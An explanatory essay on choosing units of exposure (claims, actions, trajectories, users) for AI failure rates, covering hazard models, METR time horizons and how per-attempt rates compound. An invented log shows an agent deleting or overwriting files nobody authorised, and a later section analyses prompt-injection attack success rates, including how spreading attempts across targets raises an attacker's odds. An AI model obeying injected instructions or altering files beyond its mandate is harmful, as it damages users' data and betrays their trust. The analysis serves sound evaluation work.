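# Units of exposure for AI failure rates: answers, actions, trajectories and users

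## What is a unit of exposure, and why does a failure rate need one?

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. The *unit of exposure* is what counts as one opportunity. For an AI system, that could be a single statement, a reply, a command, a whole job or a week of one person's use. Readers need to know the unit to interpret the rate, because the same record of one day's work can yield rates that differ by a factor of forty, depending on the unit.

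Suppose a small company gives five employees an AI agent, a language model that works through a task by calling tools such as a file editor. The failure the company worries about is the agent deleting or overwriting a file that nobody told it to touch. Here is an invented log for one day.

| User | Runs | Tool calls | Unauthorized file changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 60 | 0 |
| Ben | 5 | 110 | 3, all in one run |
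| Chloe | 4 | 70 | 2, in separate runs |
| Dev | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| Emil | 6 | 120 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 400 | 6, in 4 runs |

Six of the 400 tool calls did damage, so the failure rate is 1.5% per call. Four of the 20 runs contained damage, a rate of 20% per run. Three of the five people had a file damaged that day, a rate of 60% per person per day. All three rates are correct, so someone who quotes 1.5% and someone who quotes 60% don't disagree about the agent. An engineer tuning the file editor probably wants the rate per call, and whoever has to restore the files in the evening will care more about the rate per person per day.

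### The units

The numerator needs a rule of its own. A *failure event* is an occurrence that the rule counts, sometimes only above a stated level of severity. If the company counted only files without a backup, its six failures might shrink to one. For the denominator, these are the usual candidates:

| Unit | What counts as one |
|---|---|
| Claim | One checkable factual statement inside an answer |
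| Answer | One response of a model to one user message; some sources write "response" or "turn" |
| Action | One step by which an agent affects or queries its environment, usually one tool call |
| Trajectory | One complete run of an agent on one task, from instruction to stop; also "run", "session" or "episode" |
| Attempt | One try at a task, or one try by an attacker, as the evaluation defines it |
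| User-day, user-week | One person's use of a system over one day or one week |
| Deployment-year | Everybody's use of one deployed system over one year |

Most of these units nest. An answer contains claims, a trajectory contains actions, a user-day contains answers and trajectories, and a deployment-year contains all the user-days. Answers and actions don't nest within each other, though. An agent may take forty actions before it writes one answer, and a chatbot without tools writes answers without taking any actions.

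An "attempt" is not always the same unit. In a test that allows three tries at each task, an attempt is a trajectory. For an attacker who sends one message after another, it may be a single message. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 102 safety evaluations of agents and still had 17 different attempt units after translating them into a common vocabulary.

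A larger unit contains more opportunities to fail, so the share of units with at least one failure usually rises with unit size. The size of the increase depends on how many actions each unit contains and how the failures cluster.

### Probability, expected count and rate

Naming the unit still leaves an ambiguity. The 20% in the log is the *probability of at least one failure* in a trajectory. Six failures over 20 trajectories also gives 0.3, the *expected number of failures* in a trajectory. Ben's bad run causes the difference, since it enters the first figure once and the second three times. If N is the number of failures in a unit, the two quantities obey

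E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) × E[N | N ≥ 1],

where the last term is the average number of failures in those units that had any. Here that is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. The expected count can never fall below the probability, and the two agree only when no unit has more than one failure. For rare, scattered failures they are so close that the distinction hardly matters.

The gap is wider over user-days, where the probability of at least one failure is 0.6 and the expected number of failures is 1.2. A figure of 1.2 can't be mistaken for a probability, but a reader who mistakes 0.3 failures per trajectory for one will believe that 30% of trajectories go wrong when 20% do. Expected counts are convenient because they can be added. Twenty trajectories at 0.3 expected failures each give six expected failures, whereas adding their 20% probabilities gives 400%, which isn't a valid probability.

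The remaining quantity is a *rate per unit of time*. If the 20 runs took eight hours in total, the agent produced 0.75 failures per hour of running, or 18 per day of running. *The Risk of Cancer Might be Lower Than We Think*, a paper on how to express disease risk, compares such a rate to the speed of a car. Like a speed, the rate can exceed 1, and its value depends on the unit of time. It also doesn't show what share of the hours contained a failure, because Ben's three failures could all have come within a minute.

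An author who writes "rate" could mean any of these. According to the epidemiology textbook of the CDC, the US public health agency, some epidemiologists use the word only for figures with time in the denominator, while others use it for plain proportions. When 20 of 130 people fall ill after a picnic, epidemiologists customarily call 20/130 the "attack rate", although the calculation doesn't include time. People who evaluate AI use "failure rate" just as loosely.

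### How older fields declare the unit

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with automatic protection, such as a valve that opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Its main standard, IEC 61508, grades protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL), with level 4 the strictest, and it has two numerical scales for them. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), a guide from a certification company, sets out both. For SIL 2 they are:

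- an average probability of dangerous failure on demand from 10⁻³ to just under 10⁻², for a function that has to act at most once a year;
- an average frequency of dangerous failure from 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁶ per hour, for a function that has to act more often than that or works continuously.

A home smoke alarm belongs on the first scale because it has to respond to actual smoke less than once a year, if ever, even though its sensor is on day and night.

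Engineers keep two scales because failures do harm in different ways. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that a protection that seldom acts can sit broken for months without consequence, so the engineer needs to know the chance that it is broken when somebody needs it. A function that controls the position of a rail switch is never idle for that long. Its failure can lead straight to an accident, so the engineer needs to know how often it fails. Lundteigen and Rausand therefore suggest the per-demand measure for an emergency shutdown and the per-hour measure for the rail switch.

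The two scales nearly match at roughly one demand a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the hourly band for SIL 2 is equivalent to between 0.0009 and 0.009 failures a year, almost the same numbers as the per-demand band. The scales diverge as demands become more frequent, and the choice of unit starts to change the engineering. IEC 61511, the related process industry standard, permits either measure for functions that act more than once a year and gives no guidance on choosing. *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) works through the consequences for a gas flare valve with a mechanical backup.

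In the example, the tolerated risk allows the valve to fail when needed 0.01 times a year. At two demands a year, it may fail on one demand in 200, which calls for SIL 2. At 20 demands a year, a rate included only for illustration, the limit is one in 2,000, which calls for SIL 3. The hourly limit doesn't depend on how often the pressure rises. It is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, just inside the band for SIL 1, even though the tolerated risk is the same in all three cases. An AI agent's actions correspond to the demands here. If the tolerated harm per year stays the same and the agent takes ten times as many actions, the permissible failure rate per action falls to a tenth.

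Disk drives show a conversion in the other direction, from time to a yearly percentage. Manufacturers quote a *mean time between failures* (MTBF), the total running hours of many drives divided by the number of failures. A typical figure is one million hours, which eWeek's *Hard Disk MTBF* converts to a little over 114 years. This figure is extrapolated from much shorter observation and does not predict that any drive will last that long. In practice, it means a yearly failure rate of 0.88% (8,760 hours in a year / 1,000,000), so about nine of 1,000 drives running all year will fail.

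Operators with enough drives can count failures instead of extrapolating. *Facts Figures and Insights from 250000 Hard Drives* (Klein, 2021) describes how the storage company Backblaze does this, using the drive-day as its unit. In the worked example, a cohort has 17 failures in one quarter over 409,124 drive-days. Dividing the days by 365 gives about 1,121 drive-years, and 17 / 1,121 is an annualized failure rate of 1.52%. The cohort contains 5,000 drives, so someone could also report 17 / 5,000 = 0.34%, which is correct for the quarter but badly misleading if the reader takes it as an annual rate. Backblaze (2026) reported a failure rate of 1.36% for its whole fleet in 2025, across 344,196 drives.

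Converting an MTBF into the chance that a particular drive fails within a particular period requires an assumption, usually that every hour carries the same risk. *Disk Failures in the Real World* (Schroeder and Gibson, 2007) found that this doesn't hold for real disks. The times between replacements were correlated with one another and fit poorly to the exponential distribution, which constant and independent risk would produce. The average is still valid as a count of failures per drive-year, but it is little help in predicting when the failures will come.

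Epidemiologists use *person-time*, the total time researchers observed subjects while they were at risk. A person who stays healthy through five years of follow-up contributes five person-years. This measure lets people enter and leave a study on different dates. But as the CDC textbook points out, it assumes that ten people followed for one year are equivalent to one person followed for ten, which is often false for diseases that become more likely with age.

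### What a declared unit has to fix

Stating a rate "per trajectory" or "per action" leaves much about the unit undefined. Bouke requires evaluators to fix the attempt unit in advance and apply it identically across conditions, and the same rule makes sense for any other unit.

A failure rate depends on where its unit begins and ends. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) counts a thought, the action that follows and its result as one iteration, and measures the length of a trajectory in iterations. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) counts them as three steps. A log of 30 complete iterations therefore has 90 steps, and one failure in it is a rate of 3.3% per iteration or 1.1% per step. The end of a trajectory also matters, because agents often work under a *budget*, the largest number of actions, attempts, tokens or minutes that an evaluation allows. In the first study,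 one agent stops at 40 iterations and another may go on to 100, so one trajectory of the second agent can hold two and a half times as many opportunities for failure.

A failure rate also depends on how units are sampled and which ones are missing. In the invented log, picking trajectories at random gives the heaviest user, Emil, twice the weight of Ana. Averaging the five users' per-trajectory failure rates gives 17%, while pooling all the trajectories gives 20%. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of failures in tool-using agents, separates breakdowns of the test infrastructure from failures attributable to the agent, and keeps the latter in the score even when the agent used up its budget. It also reports coverage, the number of scored runs divided by the number planned. Without that ratio, a reader can't tell whether the hard cases are missing from the score.

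Some units in a sample may also offer no opportunity to fail. According to the CDC textbook, a denominator should include only people who could get the disease, so a rate of ovarian cancer should leave out men. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) handles the equivalent problem for agents by planting hazards in the agent's surroundings and recording the share of runs in which the planted text reached the agent. If a hazard reaches the agent in only 50 of 100 runs and the agent mishandles it in ten, the failure rate is 10% of all runs but 20% of the runs in which the agent encountered the hazard.

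A failure rate needs a rule for whether several failures in one unit count as one. Ben's three damaged files might stem from a single misunderstood instruction. Counting them as one failure reduces the total in the log from six to four, and the rate per action from 1.5% to 1.0%. The rule can matter far more when the unit is a group of attempts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts two common metrics, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k do. Suppose a task has eight successes in ten independent trials. Any three of those trials include at least one success, so a group of three never fails under pass@k. Under pass^k it fails 53% of the time, because only 56 of the 120 possible groups consist entirely of successes.

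How researchers count repeat events in the numerator of a rate can affect what they count in the denominator. In malaria trials, researchers commonly treat symptoms that return soon after treatment as part of the old episode, and they also subtract the treatment period from the child's time at risk. *Evaluation of the impact of disease prevention measures* (Cheung, Xu and colleagues, 2017) points out that researchers can do the first without the second. The paper recalculates the results of a trial with 393 Ugandan infants that had deducted 14 days after each attack. Removing the deduction lowered the rate from 5.40 to 4.48 episodes per person-year, and the best drug regimen's protection from 56.6% to 50.7%. Cheung and colleagues consider both calculations legitimate, but recommend the one without the deduction for a health official who wants to know how many episodes a program would prevent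 in a calendar year.

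## How does a fixed rate per action become a risk per trajectory?

The simplest conversion rests on two assumptions: each action has the same probability p of causing a failure, and the outcome of one action has no influence on the others. A trajectory of n actions is then free of failures only if all n actions go well, which happens with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The risk of the trajectory is the remainder:

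P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

For an agent that fails on one action in a thousand (p = 0.1%), the formula gives these risks:

| Actions in the trajectory | Probability of at least one failure | Expected number of failures, np |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 500 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |

About 37% of the agent's 1,000-action trajectories contain no failure, and some of the others contain two or more. The risk of at least one failure passes 50% at 693 actions.

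Multiplying p by n is quicker, and it is accurate enough when the risk is small. The product is too high by a fraction of roughly np/2, which is about 5% when np is 0.1 and 10% when np is 0.2. For much larger values of np, the exact formula is worth using. But because the product is the expected number of failures, the risk can't exceed it even when failures aren't independent.

An engineer who starts from a tolerable risk R per trajectory needs the formula the other way round:

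p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n).

To keep the risk of failure over a 500-action trajectory to 1%, an agent can fail on only about 0.002% of its actions, or one in 50,000. The agent in the table fails 50 times as often as that. At its current rate, it could take only ten actions before reaching the 1% limit.

Bouke applies the same reasoning to several runs. If each of 20 independent runs carries a 1% risk, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. But runs that share a model, an environment or a difficult task may fail together, so independence needs separate justification. Without independence, the chance can be anywhere from 1%, if the runs always fail together, to 20%, if no two ever do. In the previous section's invented log, failures cluster mildly within runs. With 1.5% per call and an average of 20 calls per run, the formula predicts damage in 26% of runs, but only 20% of the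 logged runs had damage, because three of the six failures happened in one run.

### Why the average length is not enough

Suppose the failure rate is still 0.1% per action and the average trajectory has 500 actions. If every trajectory has 500, 39% of them fail. If half have 10 actions and half have 990, the average is the same, but the short ones fail 1% of the time and the long ones 63%, so 32% fail overall.

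The difference arises because the curve of risk against length is concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening. It flattens because an action can add to a trajectory's risk only if no earlier action has failed. Cutting a 500-action trajectory to 10 actions lowers its risk by 38 percentage points, while adding those 490 actions to another 500-action trajectory raises its risk by only 23.5 points.

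The expected number of failures is 0.5 per trajectory in both cases, because it depends only on the total number of actions, which hasn't changed. If the agent continues after a failure, the failures occur in fewer trajectories when trajectory lengths vary, with an average of 1.57 per failed trajectory, compared with 1.27 when all the lengths are equal.

So putting the average length into the formula overstates the share of trajectories that fail, unless they all have the same length. Using the average length to work backwards from that share understates the failure rate per action. Someone who observed the 32% and assumed that every trajectory had 500 actions would infer a failure rate of 0.077% per action, when the true rate is 0.1%. The remedy is to calculate the risk for each length separately and then average the risks.

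Length can also be a matter of chance, since an agent may finish or give up after any action. Bouke handles this with *hazards*. A hazard is the probability of an event at a given action, provided the trajectory is still running and has not yet failed. Let e be the hazard of failure and h the combined hazard of everything that ends a trajectory, including failure. If both stay constant, the *cumulative incidence* of failure, the probability that it has occurred within K actions, is

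(e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

An agent with a 0.1% chance of failing and a 0.2% chance of finishing at each action would average 500 actions per trajectory if it never failed. Its risk of failure per trajectory never exceeds one in three, however large its action budget, because it is twice as likely to finish as to fail at each action. Limiting that risk to 10% would allow a budget of 118 actions, compared with 105 for an agent with the same failure rate that works until the budget runs out.

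The risk of failure within a fixed budget of attempts depends on the size of the failure and completion hazards as well as their ratio. In an example from Bouke, a run has up to ten attempts. If failure and completion each have a hazard of 1% per attempt, the risk of failure is 9.2%. If each has a hazard of 10%, the risk is 44.6%, because far more runs end, in failure or completion, within ten attempts.

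### The same calculation in time

For an agent that runs continuously, divide the time t into many short slices, each with a small chance of failure proportional to its length. Multiplying together the chances of getting through each slice gives, as the slices shrink,

P(no failure by time t) = e^(−λt),

where λ is the constant hazard per unit of time. The agent in the invented log had 0.75 failures per hour, so a half-hour run would carry a risk of 31%. After 55 minutes the risk would reach 50%. That period is the agent's *half-life*, equal to ln 2/λ. As with a radioactive atom, the half-life doesn't depend on age: an agent that has already worked for five hours without failing has the same chance of surviving the next 55 minutes as one that has just started.

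Clock time is an awkward unit for comparing agents because faster hardware raises the number of failures per hour even if the agent takes the same actions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it.

### Ord's half-life for AI agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure. The METR team gave AI agents 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimated how long each would take a person. For each agent, they fitted a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes.

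Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation: an agent has a constant hazard per minute of human task time. A long task consists of many subtasks in sequence, and failing any one of them fails the whole. It makes no difference whether one thinks of an hour's work as a single task or as six tasks of ten minutes. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, T₅₀, and its chance of completing a task of human length t is

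S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The horizon for a success rate p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the horizon for a success rate q, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be 0.0145 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this predicts horizons of 19 minutes at 80% and 51 seconds at 99%.

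Human minutes are a different unit of exposure from actions. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish a task several times faster than people, largely because the agents take fewer actions. Failures are also counted differently, since an agent that breaks something and repairs it before the end counts as a success. A time horizon is therefore little evidence of how often individual actions go wrong.

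Ord drew exponential curves, which assume a constant hazard, over METR's results for six agents. Overall they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. He described the evidence as only suggestive and asked for a formal test. METR's earlier figures already gave reason for doubt, because Kwa and colleagues had found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them 3.1 times shorter.

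### Does the hazard really stay constant?

Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, tested the idea with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying lifetimes:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

The parameter s sets the timescale, and κ sets how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if κ = 1, as Ord proposed, falls if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. His estimate for humans was about 0.37. He found the values below 1 reassuring, because an agent that got through the beginning of a task would become less likely to fail later.

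Ord accepted the result and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in a February 2026 post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because every model fell significantly below 1. The correction makes agents look better on tasks beyond their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. Its effect is largest where users want high reliability. The horizons below come from three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours. The log-logistic curve is the kind METR fits, with a slope that puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon, about the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

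| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, slope 1 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 39 minutes | 30 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 13 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 104 seconds | 73 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 99.9% | 10 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

We can't tell from the data which column is right. Hamilton compared the Weibull and METR's curve on 14 models, and each fit seven of them better. Ord found that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of METR's, and he concluded that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain". A tenth of a second of human work isn't a meaningful task, so the last row mostly illustrates the danger of extrapolating.

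Figures from research work show the same slow decline. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reported that the company's agents succeeded in October on 46% of tasks that would take a human two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. Squaring 46% would have given 21%. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, and squaring 23% would have given 5%. The tasks were very mixed, however. Agents succeeded on 79% of those that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

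Such a mixture can produce a declining curve by itself. Suppose the agent has a constant hazard on every task, but half of all tasks are easy for their length, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. On one-hour tasks it succeeds at 84% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones, for an average of 45%. On two-hour tasks it succeeds at 71% and 0.4%, for an average of 36%. If the hazard were constant across all tasks, the two-hour average would be 45% squared, or 20%, so an analyst who saw only the averages would conclude that the hazard falls during a task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

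METR's repeated runs show that tasks do differ this much. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks had the same hazard per human-minute and GPT-5 attempted each one six times, it would succeed every time on at most 7% of them and fail every time on at most 5%.

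Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, allowing a flexible relation between human time and difficulty. Difficulty for the AI systems barely changed between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30. If the hazard per minute were constant, a 30-minute task would involve 15 times as much exposure as a two-minute one.

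Zhao (2026) proved the objection about mixtures in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. When tasks may differ in difficulty, a Weibull curve with κ below 1 is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task, and no amount of data of the same kind can show which is correct. The same is true of METR's curves when their slope is below 1.

Zhao addresses this problem by running the same task twice. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is the average of 0.84² and 0.06², which is 36%. This equals the success rate of a single run on two-hour tasks because, under a constant hazard, two runs of a task involve the same exposure as one run of a task twice as long, whatever the mixture. If the hazard rises during a task, the chance that both runs succeed should equal the single-run success rate on tasks less than twice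 as long, and if it falls, on tasks more than twice as long.

Zhao applied the test to two overlapping METR releases, with 41,629 and 24,008 runs. No model in either release showed a clear sign of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older release, the match came at significantly less than twice the length, which points to a rising hazard. Nine of the ten strongest models in the newer release showed the same pattern in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed with people. Zhao also cites fits by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found that the 50% horizon for succeeding in four runs out of four is about 2.4 times shorter than for one run, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

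These results depend on assumptions that METR's data can't verify. Runs of one task must be independent, and the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. Most importantly, a four-hour task must behave like a two-hour task that continues. If long tasks are different in kind, the results may only mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human time. Zhao suggests testing agents on the same task cut off at several points. Until someone does this on a large scale, the hypothesis that all tasks share one hazard looks wrong, but the case that agents grow safer as they proceed is also weak. Ord probably conceded more than Hamilton's curves required, since a constant hazard within each task could have produced them.

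### METR's measurements in late 2026

The tasks used in these analyses are nearly too easy to measure the newest models. When METR (2026) released an enlarged suite in January, it acknowledged that the newest models failed on relatively few of the tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from five to 66 hours. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

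On November 20, METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that calls for judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The failure rate on such work depends on where the judges set the pass mark, a problem that automatically scored tasks mostly avoid.

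The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through METR's analysis. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the differences between people. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

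A larger gap separates METR's tasks from ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's tasks, about four hours, with internal data from Google and OpenAI. Agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and the OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. Under a constant hazard, a four-hour horizon corresponds to 0.09% per human-minute and a 16-minute horizon to 1.4%. Part of the difference probably comes from how human time is measured, because METR times people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster.

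METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, but that doesn't tell us how long they are now.

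## When does the simple conversion fail?

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n assumes that failures are independent across actions and that every action has the same chance of failure. An agent can violate either assumption while satisfying the other. The formula also assumes that the agent performs all n actions, but it may finish early or give up.

### Failures that cluster

Suppose every action still fails with probability p, but the outcomes may depend on each other in any way. The chance of at least one failure in n actions then has these limits:

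p ≤ P(at least one failure) ≤ min(1, np).

If each of a trajectory's n actions fails with probability p, the chance that the trajectory contains a failure can't be lower than p, because the first action alone fails that often. The chance equals p when the actions always fail together, and reaches its maximum, np, when no trajectory contains more than one failure. For an agent that fails on 0.1% of its actions, the limits over 500 actions are 0.1% and 50%. If failures are independent, the chance is 39%, near the top of that range.

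In practice, dependence between failures probably lowers the risk more often than it raises it, because tasks differ. An agent that misreads an ambiguous instruction is likely to get several actions wrong, while on a clear task it may get none wrong. Suppose each task has its own failure rate q, and actions within a task are independent. The share of trajectories without a failure is then the average of (1 − q)^n over all tasks. Because (1 − q)^n is a convex function of q, this average is never less than (1 − p)^n, where p is the average of q. So differences between tasks can only make the simple formula overstate the share of trajectories that fail. The formula understates it when one failure makes others less likely, for instance if an agent becomes more careful after a mistake.

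The clearest public evidence comes from tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as an email. The unit of exposure is one attempt, and a failure occurs when the agent obeys the hidden instruction. Developers often report attack success rates for both one attempt and many attempts on the same scenario, so readers can check whether the attempts are independent.

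Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which an automated attacker targets an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface. The attacker refines its approach from one attempt to the next. Without added safeguards and with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios. If attempts were independent, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%, and 200 would have made success practically certain. Anthropic notes that the attacker was unusually strong and the scenarios simplified, so rates in real deployments would probably be lower.

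Differences between scenarios could explain the gap. A common way to describe a probability that varies from case to case is the *beta distribution*, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). If each scenario's vulnerability comes from this distribution, and attempts on one scenario are independent, the chance that a scenario withstands k attempts is

[b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)].

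With a = 0.29 and b = 1.36, the chance of a successful attack is 17.6% after one attempt and 78.3% after 200, close to both reported figures. In this model, fewer than about 6% of attempts succeed in half of the scenarios, and fewer than one in a thousand succeed in 15% of them. More than half of attempts succeed in 12% of scenarios. The attacker succeeds in the weak scenarios within a few attempts, so most of the 200 attempts are made against the strong ones.

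That is only one possible reading, since a model with two adjustable parameters can easily match two numbers. A cruder model also matches them. The percentages that Anthropic reports for 200 attempts are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had 14 scenarios and the attacker broke 11. Suppose three scenarios are immune and the other 11 each give way on 22.7% of attempts. The models then predict:

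| Attempts | Independence | Beta distribution | Three of 14 scenarios immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 10 | 86% | 50% | 73% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 68% | 79% |
| 200 | practically 100% | 78% | 79% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 86% | 79% |

The predictions of the two models that fit the data differ by 23 percentage points at ten attempts, and only the beta model predicts that continuing beyond 200 attempts would produce more successes. Neither model allows for an attacker that learns as it goes, as this one did. The sample is also small. If there were 14 scenarios, 11 successes are compatible with a true rate of about 49% to 95%.

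The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for a model earlier than Opus 4.6 on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The attack success rates were 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100. A beta distribution fitted to the first and last figures predicts 27% at ten attempts. Assuming instead that 63% of the targets are equally vulnerable and the rest are immune gives 34%, close to the observed 33.6%. This was a different test of a different model, so it doesn't show which assumption is right for Opus 4.6, but it is a good reason not to rely much on the exact shape of the beta distribution.

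Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, the version before the current Fable 5.2, report results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark. The last column of this table applies the simple formula to the single-attempt rates.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Observed | Under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older benchmark) | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older benchmark) | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
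| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

For Opus 5, the observed 2.0% is somewhat below the predicted 3.0%. Rounding can't explain all of the difference, because even 0.15%, the lowest single-attempt rate that rounds to 0.2%, would predict 2.2%. For Fable 5.1, rounding accounts for the difference. The card's rounded single-attempt rate of 0.1% would predict 1.5% at 15 attempts, and the observed 1.0% would then suggest clustering. But the card also reports five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and that rate predicts the observed 1.0% if attempts are independent.

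This agreement doesn't show that attacks on Fable 5.1 are independent. The benchmark has 37 scenarios, or about 190 runs each if the runs are evenly spread. Even if all five successes came from one scenario, the rate at 15 attempts would be about 0.9%. When failures are this rare, clustering is hard to detect from a curve that ends at 15 attempts. The card's breakdown by type of task does show some clustering, with a rate at 15 attempts of 4.1% in graphical computer use, 0.3% in coding and zero in other tool use.

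The rates also depend on which scenarios are tested. On the enlarged benchmark in the Fable 5.1 card, Opus 5's rates were 0.4% at one attempt and 4.8% at 15, about twice those in the Opus 5 card. The test conditions had also changed, because some requests to Opus 5 now went to an older model.

Opus 5 shows clustering most clearly in the graphical computer-use test, where the attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios. With extended reasoning and no added safeguards, 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (about 15), all in the same scenario. If each attempt had succeeded independently at that rate, the attacker would have broken about nine of the 14 scenarios. The attacker had trained on these scenarios, so which one broke may reflect the attacks it had learned as much as the model's weaknesses.

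An attacker's chances therefore depend on how the attempts are spread, even when the success rate per attempt stays at 0.54%. If the attacker makes 200 attempts on one scenario picked at random from the 14, the chance of at least one success is 7%, because attempts succeeded in only one scenario. If the attacker makes one attempt on each of 200 targets, each picked at random from the same 14 scenarios, the chance is 66%.

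### Hazards that change during a run

Now suppose the chance of failure varies from one action to the next. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the hazards at successive actions, and the agent keeps going unless it fails, then

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ).

This formula holds whether or not failures are independent, because each hazard is the probability that an action fails given that no earlier action has failed. The simple conversion is the special case in which all the hazards equal p.

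When the hazards are small, the risk over a complete run depends almost entirely on their sum. An agent with a hazard of 0.9% at each of its first 50 actions and 0.011% at each of the next 450 has a 39% risk over 500 actions, the same as an agent with a constant hazard of 0.1%. But over the first 50 actions, the first agent's risk is 36% and the second's is 5%. If both agents continue to 1,000 actions at their latest hazards, their risks are 43% and 63% respectively. So an average failure rate from 500-action runs correctly predicts the risk for other 500-action runs, but can be far off for any other length.

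Clustering can make the hazard appear to change. In the beta model of the Opus 4.6 results, the hazard is 17.6% at the first attempt, 2.7% at the tenth and 0.14% at the 200th. It falls because the weak scenarios drop out, even though no scenario becomes harder to break. Zhao found the same ambiguity in time-horizon data, and here too, resolving it requires repeated runs of the same scenario.

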